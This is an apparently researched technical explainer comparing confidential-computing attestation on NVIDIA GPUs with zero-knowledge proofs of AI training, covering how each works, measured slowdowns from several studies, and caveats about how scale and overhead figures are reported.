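# Confidential computing and cryptographic proofs of training: measured overhead and largest demonstrated scale

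## How the two methods attest a training run, and how their costs are counted

Outsiders usually have only the developer's word for which data and procedure were used to train an AI model, how much computation the training took, and whether the released weights are the ones it produced. Two technologies can provide evidence for some of these claims. Confidential computing runs the training on processors that shield a program from the machine's own operator and sign a statement about the software they loaded. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a stated computation was carried out correctly, which a third party can check without seeing the private data or weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that confidential computing requires outsiders to trust the chip's manufacturer and the absence of leaks in the hardware, while a proof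 relies only on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve. Confidential computing typically adds a percentage to the running time, whereas proofs multiply it by a thousand or more.

### One training step

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, most of them arranged in matrices. Training reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the weights over many small steps. Each step begins with a forward pass, which multiplies a batch of tokens through the matrices layer by layer and produces a loss, a single number that measures how badly the model predicted the text. The intermediate results are called activations. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for every weight, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with that weight. The step ends with the weight update, in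 which an optimizer moves each weight slightly against its gradient, usually using running averages of earlier gradients that it keeps in memory.

Training a large model takes many GPUs, which must exchange data. If each GPU processes its own share of the batch, the GPUs must sum their gradients before the update, using a collective operation called an all-reduce. When a model is too large for one GPU, the GPUs must also exchange data during the forward and backward passes, because each holds only a slice of a matrix or a few of the layers.

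A simple rule gives the amount of arithmetic. For each token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition during the forward pass, so two operations. The backward pass needs two matrix products for every one in the forward pass, one for the gradient of the weights and one for the gradient of the layer's input, which makes four more. Hence:

floating-point operations for a run ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

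A model of 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations by this count. With 4 million tokens in a batch, that is 3.75 million steps of roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations each. The rule leaves out the part of attention that needs more operations as the text gets longer. For models that use only some of their weights on each token, the parameter count should include just those weights. The factor of 6 falls to about 4 for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the base model and trains small added matrices, because frozen weights need no gradient of their own.

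### What confidential mode signs

An NVIDIA GPU can enter confidential mode only when it works with a confidential virtual machine, a guest system whose memory the CPU encrypts under a key that the host never holds (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*). Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP provide such virtual machines. The host passes the GPU through to the virtual machine, the GPU and its driver negotiate session keys, and data is then encrypted whenever it crosses the link between CPU and GPU. Data in the GPU's own memory is in plaintext, because the GPU could not otherwise compute on it, and hardware barriers keep the host out.

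This layout determines which parts of training slow down. Asad and Grunseid (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that confidential computing barely slows the GPU's arithmetic and that the overhead arises where data cross an encrypted boundary. In a training step, these crossings are copies between CPU and GPU through bounce buffers, commands that start each GPU operation, and, from the Blackwell generation on, collectives between GPUs. A run's slowdown therefore depends on how much of each step it spends on crossings that it cannot overlap with computation.

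Attestation is separate from encryption and happens mostly at the start. According to *C8s* (2026), which describes a confidential cluster architecture, the CPU's secure processor computes a digest of the firmware, kernel, initial filesystem and user-space software before the guest system boots. The hardware then signs a report containing this digest. To attest the GPU, the verifier sends it a nonce, a fresh random number that prevents the reuse of an old answer. The GPU returns a signed report containing the nonce and measurements of its state. The signing key traces back to an identity that NVIDIA burns into the chip during manufacture. In *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for AI work across confidential CPUs and GPUs, the verifier then reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, fetches NVIDIA's reference values for them, and compares each measurement with its reference.

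After doing all this, an outsider knows that a genuine GPU in confidential mode is attached to a virtual machine that started from a particular software image. If the image contains the training program, the outsider can also identify that program by its hash. The hash doesn't show what the program does, so the developer still has to show the source code to the outsider or to an auditor both sides accept.

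The two reports do not identify the training data, the number of steps or the resulting weights, so the loaded software has to supply these itself. It can hash the dataset and the starting weights before the first step, then at intervals hash the current checkpoint together with the previous log entry, which fixes the order of the entries. At the end it needs a way to attach the log to the hardware's signature. AMD's reports allow this because the signature covers both what the machine loaded and data that the guest chooses when it requests the report, according to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026).

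Older research systems used the same technique on Intel's SGX, a TEE that protects a single process (an "enclave") instead of a whole virtual machine. In *GOAT* (2020), the enclave signs a message that combines a hash of the final weights, a version number, a hash of the training dataset and the client's public key. In *Laminator* (2024), the enclave trains the model on given data and then puts a hash of the output in the report's user-data field. A more recent design, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), works with GPUs that have no confidential mode. A CPU TEE keeps the model and optimizer state, sends the heavy gradient computation to an ordinary GPU, and recomputes random samples of the results. In each case the hardware attests the program, and the claim about training depends on that program being correct, so a mistake in the logging code is as damaging as a flaw in the chip.

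The usual threat model also fits this purpose imperfectly. Confidential computing developed in the cloud, where a customer distrusts the operator of a rented machine. Here the outsider distrusts the developer, who writes the software and may also own the building. Gu and colleagues note that the design does not cover sophisticated physical attacks on the chip. Allen and colleagues add that server TEEs gave up some protection against physical attackers in exchange for speed, and that recent attacks exploit this by tapping the memory bus. They conclude that someone has to assess the machine's physical surroundings separately. For a developer's own data centre, that means seals, inspections or a trusted host, and no benchmark of step time includes their cost.

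### How a zero-knowledge proof covers a training step

In a proof of training, the prover, normally the developer, knows the weights and the data, while the verifier knows only short fingerprints of them and a public description of the training procedure. The prover wants to show that it knows data and weights matching those fingerprints, and that the procedure turns the weights before a step into the weights after it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the training algorithm stays public, even where it is a trade secret, because the proof or the verification procedure encodes it. Proofs therefore keep the algorithm no more private than attestation does, and possibly less, since an attested program needs to be open only to whoever audits it.

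The prover first translates the computation into arithmetic over a finite field, typically the integers modulo a large prime number. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 is 2 and 5 × 4 is 6. The field has no fractions in the ordinary sense, so the prover must convert weights to fixed-point numbers. With a scale of 65,536, a weight of 0.75 becomes the integer 49,152. The proof covers this fixed-point computation. If the developer trained in 16-bit floating point, the rounding differs and the proven weights are not the ones from the original run. For them to match, the developer would have to train in the proof's number format.

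The prover also needs a commitment, the fingerprint mentioned above, which fixes a weight matrix or a layer's activations so that the prover cannot change them later without detection. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) distinguishes two common constructions. One encodes the data and hashes them in a tree, and the other computes a weighted sum of up to millions of points on an elliptic curve. With either construction, the prover can later "open" the commitment by revealing one value derived from the data and proving that it agrees with the fingerprint.

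Matrix products make up most of a training step, and for these the standard tool is the sumcheck protocol. A two-by-two case is small enough to do by hand. Suppose the prover has committed to A and B and claims that their product is C:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| B | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| C | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |

The verifier can check C without redoing the multiplication, which matters for large matrices. It picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2. The first merges two rows into one, with weights 1 − 3 = −2 and 3, so the rows of A become −2 × (1, 2) + 3 × (3, 4) = (7, 8). The second merges two columns, with weights 1 − 2 = −1 and 2, so the columns of B become −1 × (5, 7) + 2 × (6, 8) = (7, 9). Applying both merges to C gives the single number 121. If C is correct, 7 × 7 + 8 × 9 must also equal 121, which it does.

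Sumcheck now reduces that two-term sum to a single term. The prover fits a straight line to each pair of factors. The line 7 + x equals 7 at x = 0 and 8 at x = 1, and the line 7 + 2x equals 7 and 9 at the same points. The prover sends the product of the lines, g(x) = 49 + 21x + 2x². The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 49 + 72 = 121, picks another random number, say 5, and computes g(5) = 204. The prover then opens its commitments to A and B at the point that the random numbers define. The openings give 12 and 17, whose product is 204, matching g(5).

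Suppose the prover had written 51 instead of 50. C would merge to 127, and the prover would need a different polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 127. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at most at two points. In a field with about 2²⁵⁵ elements, the chance that the verifier's random number is one of those points is negligible. Sums in a real matrix product have thousands of terms, but each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds.

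Neural networks also use non-linear functions that do not reduce to sums and products, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *zkDL* (2023), an early system for proving training, names these functions as a central difficulty because proof systems do not support them natively. The common solution is a lookup table of all valid input-output pairs, which the prover and verifier agree on in advance. The prover then shows that every pair in its computation occurs in the table. For ReLU on 8-bit numbers, the table needs only 256 rows. The computation required grows with the size of the table and the number of lookups, and each activation that passes through such a function needs at least one lookup.

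Each training step's proof must begin with the same fingerprint of the weights that the previous step's proof ended with, so that the proofs link the starting weights to the final ones. Some systems combine the proofs of many steps into one proof. This reduces the verifier's work, but the prover still has to process every step.

### Why the prover pays so much

Most of the proof's overhead comes from steps other than sumcheck. According to Xia and colleagues, the sumcheck prover's work for a matrix product grows only linearly with the size of the matrices, which for large square matrices is far less work than the multiplication itself.

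The first source of proving overhead is the number format. GPUs are fast at AI because they have special units for 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. Field elements in the elliptic-curve systems are about 256 bits wide, so multiplying two of them takes many smaller multiplications, and until recently provers did not use these units. Newer systems use fields of 31 to 64 bits, which reduces the overhead but does not eliminate it.

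A second reason is that the prover must account for values that ordinary training can discard, such as activations the backward pass has already used. Cryptographers call these values, together with every lookup, the witness. The witness is much larger for training than for inference. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) names gradients, optimizer states and the random sampling of data as the additions. The prover must also commit to much of the witness, either by encoding and hashing it or by computing elliptic-curve sums over it. Xia and colleagues cite a commitment scheme that takes 463 seconds on a high-end server CPU for a single polynomial with 2²⁸ coefficients, about 1.1 gigabytes of data. A large witness also may not fit into GPU memory, so the prover can spend further time moving it in and out.

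Xia and colleagues timed six provers and found no common bottleneck. The operation that took the most time depended on the proof system and the length of the input. A chip that speeds up one operation therefore does not speed up the whole proof by the same factor.

LoRA requires less commitment work than full training because the base model never changes. The prover commits to it once and reuses the commitment in every step. In full training, each update changes every weight, so the prover has to update the commitment each time. Papers often list the time for the one-off commitment separately, so a published proving time may not include it.

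### Slowdown factors and proving rates

The slowdown factor is the time with the protection or proof divided by the time without it. Published figures for confidential GPUs often give a loss of throughput instead, which is not the same number. If a machine loses a fraction L of its throughput, then:

slowdown factor = 1 / (1 − L)

An 18% loss of throughput means each step takes 1.22 times as long, or 22% longer. A 32% loss gives a factor of 1.47, but if the 32% is rounded to the nearest percent, the true factor could be anywhere from 1.46 to 1.48. For losses of a few percent, the throughput loss and the added time are nearly equal, which may be why many texts mix them.

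A slowdown factor is reliable only if the two runs it compares are otherwise identical, so Asad and Grunseid ran each workload twice on the same host with the same disks and GPUs, and changed only the confidential settings. They warn that confidential mode disables the usual GPU profiling and makes the standard event timers unreliable, so the trustworthy figures come from wall-clock throughput or from a hardware clock on the GPU. Leftover state from earlier work on the GPU can also distort a result, so they rebooted the machine between runs. An early run without a reboot showed 16% overhead, when the correct figure was 2%.

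The baseline matters even more with proofs. Suppose a training step takes 10¹³ operations and a prover needs 1,000 seconds to prove it. A GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second runs the plain step in 0.1 seconds, so the slowdown factor is 10,000. A CPU that sustains 10¹² operations per second takes 10 seconds, which lowers the factor to 100 even though the proof still takes 1,000 seconds. A paper may therefore report a low ratio because its prover is fast or only because its baseline is slow.

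The proving rate does not depend on the choice of baseline. It is the number of floating-point operations in the original training computation that a proof covers, divided by the prover's time in seconds. In the example, it is 10¹⁰ operations per second. The rate does depend on the prover's hardware, so rates from one CPU core and a data-centre GPU are not directly comparable.

The operation count also helps check reported overhead ratios. Xia and colleagues report factors of 92 and 143 for tiny networks on a CPU, and of 5,000 to 11,100 for LoRA steps on a 7-billion-parameter model with an A100 GPU. The highest factor is for a proof that took 253 seconds on 2,048 tokens, which implies a plain step of 23 milliseconds. But such a step requires nearly 6 × 10¹³ operations, which would take at least 180 milliseconds on an A100 at its peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The baseline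 therefore probably covers only part of the step. Measured against a full step, the factor is at most about 1,400, which is consistent with the rough factor of a thousand given in the LoRA prover's own paper.

### What "largest model" can mean

Claims about scale are harder to compare than claims about speed because the same phrase can refer to several different achievements. Parameter count, the most common measure, can mislead on its own. In a LoRA run, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million frozen weights, while the two small matrices beside it hold about 131,000 trained weights at a typical rank of 16, or 0.8% as many. A proof for a "13-billion-parameter model" may therefore cover updates to well under 1% of that many parameters.

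The scale of a demonstration also depends on the number of steps. A pretraining batch of 4 million tokens is about 2,000 times larger than a proof of one step on 2,048 tokens covers, and a long run has millions of such batches. For confidential GPUs, the number of steps matters less, since the overhead per step should stay about the same over time. The number of devices matters more. Eight GPUs in one server communicate over links that the hardware can encrypt, while a cluster also sends gradients over a network between servers. Asad and Grunseid leave that network traffic out of their measurements.

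Some results come from running a system at the stated size, and others are estimates for that size. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers fourteen model configurations from 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Its efficiency figures come from timing individual operators on synthetic data with each model's dimensions, then adding up those times according to how often each operator occurs. Similarly, Xia and colleagues time an inference proof for one layer and multiply by 32 to get 25.5 minutes for the whole model. Such estimates are reasonable where layers repeat, but they can miss limits that appear only when the entire model runs, such as memory. In Xia and colleagues' measurements, a 13-billion-parameter LoRA step on 2,048 tokens needed more memory than the 40-gigabyte A100 has and ran only on the 80-gigabyte version.

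## Hopper GPUs: a few percent for serving, several-fold in one training test

Confidential mode first appeared in Hopper, the NVIDIA generation that includes the H100 and H200 GPUs. Most measurements on these chips cover inference (running a finished model to answer requests) on a single GPU, and the best-known of them found a performance loss of less than 7%. In a study of training on several Hopper GPUs, steps took eight times as long on average and about 42 times as long in the worst case. Training on several GPUs sends data across encrypted boundaries far more often than inference on one GPU does. The training study also needed a custom substitute for NVIDIA's encryption software, which probably explains most of the gap.

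### The path between CPU and GPU

Suppose a program copies a batch of training data to the GPU. Normally the GPU reads the batch directly from the computer's main memory over PCIe, the standard link between a CPU and its accelerators. It cannot read a confidential virtual machine's encrypted memory in this way, so each copy takes four steps, protected by session keys that, according to Gu and colleagues, differ for each kind of traffic:

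1. The CPU encrypts the data with a session key and computes an authentication tag, a short checksum that exposes tampering.
2. It places the encrypted data in the bounce buffer, which lies outside the virtual machine's protected memory.
3. The GPU fetches the data from the bounce buffer over PCIe.
4. The GPU checks the tag and decrypts the data into its own memory.

Results travel back along the same path. The slow part is the encryption on the CPU. Asad and Grunseid, testing the newer B200 GPU, found that only about one CPU core at a time encrypts traffic for each GPU, which limits large copies to roughly 10 gigabytes per second. Using more threads did not help, and with sixteen threads the rate fell to 5.4 gigabytes per second. Small copies, up to about 64 kilobytes, have a fixed setup time of 3 to 6 microseconds.

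Tinfoil, a company that serves AI models in confidential mode, published measurements for both Hopper and the next generation, Blackwell, in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026). Copies to the GPU are normally faster when a program "pins" a region of main memory so that the GPU can read it directly, but confidential mode prevents this direct access. On Hopper, pinned copies kept only about 18% of their normal speed. On Blackwell, they fell from 55.7 gigabytes per second to between 4 and 11, while ordinary copies fell only from 19.2 to 15.0. Pinning, a standard optimization in training programs, can therefore make copies slower in confidential mode.

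The sources disagree on where the bounce buffer is. Verma and Drean give the example of a staging area that the Linux kernel provides for all devices. Asad and Grunseid traced that area and found only disk and network traffic in it, so the NVIDIA driver evidently manages separate buffers for the GPU. Enlarging the kernel's buffer therefore probably won't speed up GPU copies.

The second kind of traffic is commands from the CPU to the GPU. The most common command is a kernel launch, which starts one GPU function such as a matrix product. The CPU normally writes launches into a queue that the GPU reads directly, but in confidential mode each launch has to cross an encrypted channel. On the B200, this raised the time per launch from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. Verma and Drean found that launches on Hopper were 2.0 times slower when the CPU sent them in a stream and 2.6 times slower when it waited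 for each result.

Confidential mode can also leave the GPU waiting for work. When a language model generates text, the CPU reads back each new token, usually in the background while it prepares the next step. In confidential mode this small copy can block the program that requested it, so the GPU finishes one step with no further work queued. On the B200, this reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's throughput by 34% to 39% with unmodified serving software. After Asad and Grunseid moved the copy to a separate thread, a 72-billion-parameter model lost about 1% or less of its throughput in most tests.

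A fixed cost matters much more for a short computation than for a long one. Suppose a computation needs 200 launches, each of which takes 12 microseconds longer, and that the GPU has to wait for all of them. Confidential mode then adds 2.4 milliseconds:

| | Without confidential mode | With confidential mode | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating one token | 5 ms | 7.4 ms | 1.48 |
| Processing a large batch | 500 ms | 502.4 ms | 1.005 |

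The real overhead is often lower because the CPU can send launches ahead of time while the GPU is still busy. Software can also record a sequence of launches as a "CUDA graph" and start it with one command. Asad and Grunseid tested this with an artificial token-generation step of 181 launches. When the CPU sent every launch separately, confidential mode raised the step time from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds, a factor of 2.41. With a single graph, the time rose from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds, or 4%. The 3.7-millisecond increase without a graph exceeds the 2.2 milliseconds that 181 launches would add at 12 microseconds each, so 12 microseconds is better read as a minimum.

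### Where the 7% comes from

The single-digit figure comes from *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Phala Network, Fudan University and the cloud company io.net. The work was supported by a grant from io.net and the IOG Foundation. The researchers ran three models on one H100 and one H200 with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, had to be compressed to 4 bits per weight to fit on one GPU. The requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and each had up to 1,500 tokens of input and output combined.

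| GPU and model | Throughput loss, one request at a time | Throughput loss, many requests | Added time to first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, Llama 3.1 8B | 6.9% | 3.2% | 19.0% |
| H100, Phi-3 14B | 4.6% | 2.3% | 18.0% |
| H100, Llama 3.1 70B | −0.1% | −0.4% | −0.4% |
| H200, Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8% | 7.6% | 21.0% |
| H200, Phi-3 14B | 6.2% | 7.4% | 25.6% |
| H200, Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3% | 0.6% | 3.8% |

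Zhu and colleagues summarize these results as an overhead below 7% for most typical queries and close to zero for larger models and longer sequences. The 7% figure fairly describes throughput on the H100, but on the H200 the 8B model lost between 8.7% and 8.9% of its throughput at every length they tested. The figure also does not cover the delay before the first token, which grew by 18% to 26% for the two smaller models.

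The evidence for the effect of length is weak. On the H100, the 8B model lost 7.2% on sequences of up to 100 tokens and 6.7% on sequences of 501 to 1,500 tokens, but on the H200, the 14B model's loss rose slightly with length, from 5.7% to 6.4%. All the values near zero come from the 70B model.

Even without confidential mode, that model ran very slowly on the H100, generating 2.48 tokens per second, or one every 403 milliseconds. The H100's memory can deliver 3.9 terabytes per second, so reading 35 gigabytes of compressed weights should take only about 9 milliseconds. The software evidently spent most of its time on something else, perhaps unpacking the weights. Confidential mode added 0.56 milliseconds per token for the 8B model and 0.69 for the 14B model. An increase of that size would be less than 0.2% of a 403-millisecond step, but about 3% of a 20-millisecond step. The near-zero overhead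 on the H100 is therefore mostly a result of the slow baseline. Larger models probably do lose less, since Verma and Drean also found a loss of 8% for an 8B model and 1% for a 70B model on a single H200.

A second study, *Confidential LLM Inference*, found similar figures for a small model, Llama 2 7B, on a rented H100 with a newer version of vLLM.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), which Intel partly funded, measured an overhead of 4.4% to 7.5% that shrank as batches and inputs grew. The paper attributes the overhead to PCIe transfers and kernel launches, and warns that training moves far more data between CPU and GPU than inference does.

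That warning applies more to image models than to language models. A batch of 1,024 images at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels takes up about 620 megabytes in 32-bit numbers and takes 62 milliseconds to transfer at 10 gigabytes per second. A batch of 4 million text tokens is only 16 megabytes and takes 1.6 milliseconds. Transferring a language model's data should therefore add little to a training step that lasts seconds, unless the program keeps part of the model or the optimizer state in main memory.

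### Higher figures for inference on the same chips

In July 2026, researchers at Mozilla and its subsidiary Anonym published a less favourable result in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026). They rented an H100 from Google Cloud and sent requests at a fixed rate, 10 per second for Mistral-7B and 5 per second for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
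|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, normal mode | 1,459 | 994 |
| Tokens per second, confidential mode | 1,239 | 820 |
| Slowdown factor | 1.18 | 1.21 |
| Throughput loss | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Added time to first token | 21.8% | 27.8% |

Wang and colleagues report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, as percentages of the throughput with confidential computing on. Dividing by the throughput with it off, as Zhu and colleagues do, gives losses of 15.0% and 17.5%, still at least twice the loss of the 8B model on the H100.

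The first-token delays are not comparable. Zhu and colleagues measured 24 to 55 milliseconds for their two smaller models, whereas the delays here ran from 280 to 504 seconds. In a separate test with up to 100 requests in progress, the same server completed at most 1.54 Mistral requests per second without confidential mode. Requests arriving at 10 per second therefore heavily overloaded it, and most of the delay was time in the queue. A server with lower throughput clears its queue more slowly, so the 21.8% largely repeats the throughput result.

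The larger model lost more here, in apparent contrast to the earlier finding, possibly because it does less computation between crossings. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, fewer than Mistral-7B uses. In confidential mode, its throughput stopped improving at 0.84 requests per second with 32 requests in progress, while in normal mode it rose to 1.01 with 40. Wang and colleagues did not profile transfers or launches, so the cause of the higher losses they measured is unknown. They suggest reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity for similar servers.

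*EnclaveX* reports even higher overheads for a single H200 running Llama 3.1 8B. Confidential mode increased the time between tokens by 73.9% with one request at a time and by 35.2% with 64. The overhead that the paper describes as negligible is only that of the software layer it adds to a machine already in confidential mode. The paper also lists throughput overheads of 62.8% and 35.0%. These are probably increases in time per token, because a 35% loss of throughput would make each token take 54% longer.

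Faster software could explain part of the difference. The *EnclaveX* test used TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's optimized serving program, and 8-bit weights. At that precision, an 8-billion-parameter model occupies 8 gigabytes, which an H200 can read in about 1.7 milliseconds. Zhu and colleagues measured 7.5 milliseconds per token for the same model on an H200, and confidential mode added 0.73 milliseconds. Added to a 1.7-millisecond step, the same 0.73 milliseconds would be a 43% overhead. A percentage overhead for confidential inference therefore means little without the speed of the unprotected system.

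### Training on several GPUs

None of these tests required GPUs to exchange data. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined data-parallel training, the simplest form of training that requires this exchange. Each GPU holds a full copy of the model and exchanges only gradients with the others.

The researchers, all at the University of Southern California, tested seven models. In each step, each GPU processed 1,024 samples for GraphSAGE, which works on graph data, and for the image classifiers ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Each GPU processed 128 samples for two sizes of the language model BERT. For GPT-2-Large and GPT-2-XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, each GPU processed one sample because no more fit in memory.

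The GPUs summed their gradients with a ring all-reduce. With four GPUs, each one divides its gradients into four pieces and sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes the result on. After three steps, each GPU holds the complete sum of one piece, and three more steps distribute the finished pieces to all GPUs. If the links between GPUs are untrusted, each GPU must encrypt what it sends and decrypt what it receives at each of the six steps, a total of 12 operations per GPU. For *n* GPUs, the total is 4 × (*n* − 1) per GPU.

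A training step contains many all-reduces. PyTorch, the software framework used here, collects gradients in "buckets" and starts an all-reduce as soon as a bucket is full, so that the exchange can overlap with the rest of the backward pass. This works well without encryption: for GPT-2-XL, the exchanges took at most 2.6% of the backward pass. But if a step has *k* all-reduces, the number of cryptographic operations on each GPU becomes:

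operations per step = 4 × *k* × (*n* − 1)

GraphSAGE has two all-reduces per step and so needs 24 operations on four GPUs. GPT-2-XL has 142 and needs 1,704. The first version of the paper reports these slowdowns:

| GPUs | Operations per step for GPT-2-XL | Slowdown factors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 568 | 1.61 (GraphSAGE) to 16.8 (GPT-2-Large) |
| 4 | 1,704 | 1.85 (GraphSAGE) to 41.6 (GPT-2-XL), average about 8 |
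| 8 | 3,976 | 11.7 overall, 81.8 for GPT-2-XL |

The worst case on four GPUs is slightly uncertain because the abstract and conclusion give 41.6 for GPT-2-XL, while one passage in the results gives 42.4 for GPT-2-Large. Both models raise the average considerably.

Their batch size makes the ratio look especially bad. The amount of gradient data a GPU exchanges depends on the size of the model, so it is the same after one sample as after a thousand. Real training runs process far more data per exchange, if necessary by first adding up the gradients of several small batches. If the GPT-2-XL run processed 32 single-sample batches before each exchange and the added time stayed the same, the ratio would fall from 41.6 to about 2.3.

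The number of operations also seems to matter more than the amount of data. In a ring all-reduce, going from two GPUs to four triples the number of operations but increases the data each GPU sends by only half, because the pieces become smaller. Lee and colleagues found that the protected GPT-2 steps took 2.9 times as long on four GPUs as on two, and 6.6 times as long on eight, close to the threefold and sevenfold increases in the number of operations. Each operation must therefore have added a large delay that hardly depended on the size of the piece.

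The encryption method adds to the overhead. NVIDIA's confidential mode uses AES-GCM, which encrypts blocks of data independently, so a GPU can spread the work across thousands of parallel threads. The authentication tag is harder to parallelize because the calculation for each block depends on the result for the previous one. Lee and colleagues split this chain into several shorter ones that the GPU could process at the same time, so their results already include this optimization.

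A later version of the paper adds a simpler remedy, increasing the PyTorch setting *bucket_cap_mb* so that each bucket holds more gradient data. Larger buckets mean fewer all-reduces and fewer cryptographic operations, but the first exchange starts later and overlaps less with the backward pass. The best setting removed most of the added time, though protected training on four GPUs still took 3.03 times as long as unprotected training. The later version reports an average of 8.68 times without this change and the same maximum as the first version, 41.64 times.

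### How far the training result applies to real servers

Verma and Drean write that this study used "emulated drivers", and its methods section largely confirms this. NVIDIA had described its protocols for training on several GPUs but had not publicly released drivers that supported such training within one confidential virtual machine. Gu and colleagues had the same problem and could test only one of the eight H100s in their server. Lee and colleagues therefore reproduced the encryption outside the driver, using OpenSSL on the CPU and their own programs on the GPU. The slowdowns they measured depend on how fast those programs ran, and NVIDIA's implementation could be much faster or work differently.

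NVIDIA later released a mode for eight-GPU Hopper servers, called Protected PCIe, that encrypts traffic between CPU and GPU but not traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. The later version of the paper notes this and says its own threat model is stricter because only the CPU and GPU packages are trusted. A Hopper server in this mode therefore doesn't perform the encryption that accounts for most of the overhead in the paper's results.

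On a server with eight H200s, Verma and Drean found that confidential mode added 9 to 13 microseconds to each small exchange between GPUs and reduced large transfers to 94% of their normal speed. They attribute the delay to work that NVIDIA's firmware does for every operation between GPUs, though they could not inspect the firmware.

Based on these figures, GPT-2-XL's 142 all-reduces would add roughly 1.8 milliseconds to a step, at 13 microseconds each. If each of the six transfers within an all-reduce had the full delay, the total would be 11 milliseconds. These additions are about 9% and 55% of 20 milliseconds, the shortest unprotected step of any model in the two-GPU tests. The percentages would be lower if GPT-2-XL's step takes longer than that, and neither is close to a factor of 41.6. In full training measurements on eight-GPU Hopper and Blackwell servers, steps likewise took 11% to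 48% longer, even though Blackwell does encrypt the links between GPUs.

The advice to use larger buckets should still apply, because real Hopper servers also add a fixed delay to each exchange. The stricter threat model also matters when the developer owns the server it wants to attest. With Protected PCIe, an outsider has to trust that nobody read or altered the gradients between GPUs, because encrypting the PCIe link cannot establish this.

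## Training models of 31 to 70 billion parameters on eight confidential GPUs

Two studies from June 2026 timed training jobs on eight-GPU servers with NVIDIA's confidential drivers. Confidential mode made each training step 11% to 48% longer. Verma and Drean ran one at Tinfoil, and Asad and Grunseid ran the other at Confidential.ai. Both companies sell confidential hosting, so the authors know the technology well but have an interest in showing it is practical.

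Such tests became possible on Blackwell only recently. NVIDIA's release notes for driver version 580 list a multi-GPU confidential mode only for Hopper. Both studies used version 595.

### What the two studies ran

Verma and Drean fine-tuned two openly available models, Gemma 4 31B on eight H200s and Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s, using NVIDIA's NeMo AutoModel software. For each model, they tested both full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, and LoRA. They ran each configuration once with confidential mode and once without. They report the median throughput after warm-up, usually over 80 to 100 steps.

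The median keeps a few slow steps from distorting the result, but it can't correct for a problem that affects a whole run, such as leftover state on the GPU. Each mode was run once, so a gap of three percentage points between two configurations could be chance, though losses of 18% to 32% are clearly real.

Asad and Grunseid trained two in-house models on eight B200s with NVIDIA's Megatron-core and Transformer Engine libraries. One was a dense model of 41 billion parameters, which uses all its weights on every token. They split it by tensor parallelism, in which each GPU holds a slice of every large matrix and the GPUs combine their partial results with all-reduces in each layer. The other was a mixture-of-experts model of about 43 billion parameters. Its experts sat on different GPUs, and tokens reached them through an all-to-all, in which every GPU sends different data to every other. The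 models are private, so outsiders cannot repeat these runs exactly. The paper gives one step time per mode, with no measure of spread.

| Study | Model and GPUs | Training method | Step time without and with confidential mode | Throughput loss | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B, 8 H200s | All weights | not given | 18.0% | 1.22 |
| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B, 8 H200s | LoRA | not given | 32.3% | 1.48 |
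| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B, 8 B300s | All weights | not given | 21.0% | 1.27 |
| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B, 8 B300s | LoRA | not given | 29.7% | 1.42 |
| Asad and Grunseid | 41B dense, 8 B200s | All weights, 16-bit (BF16) | 13.95 s, 15.8 s | 11.7% | 1.13 |
| Asad and Grunseid | 41B dense, 8 B200s | All weights, 8-bit (FP8) | 14.5 s, 18.0 s | 19.4% | 1.24 |
| Asad and Grunseid | 43B mixture-of-experts, 8 B200s | All weights | 2.16 s, 2.40 s | 10.0% | 1.11 |

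Asad and Grunseid summarize the training overhead as 10% to 13%, which leaves out their FP8 run at 24%. Verma and Drean summarize theirs as an 18% to 32% loss of throughput, and their steps took 22% to 48% longer. When both use the same measure and the FP8 run is included, the two ranges overlap, because the FP8 run falls between the two runs in which Verma and Drean trained all weights.

The table cannot show whether Hopper or Blackwell has lower overhead, because each GPU was tested with a different model. Llama on Blackwell had more overhead than Gemma on Hopper when all weights were trained, but less with LoRA.

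### NVIDIA's own figures and the lack of independent ones

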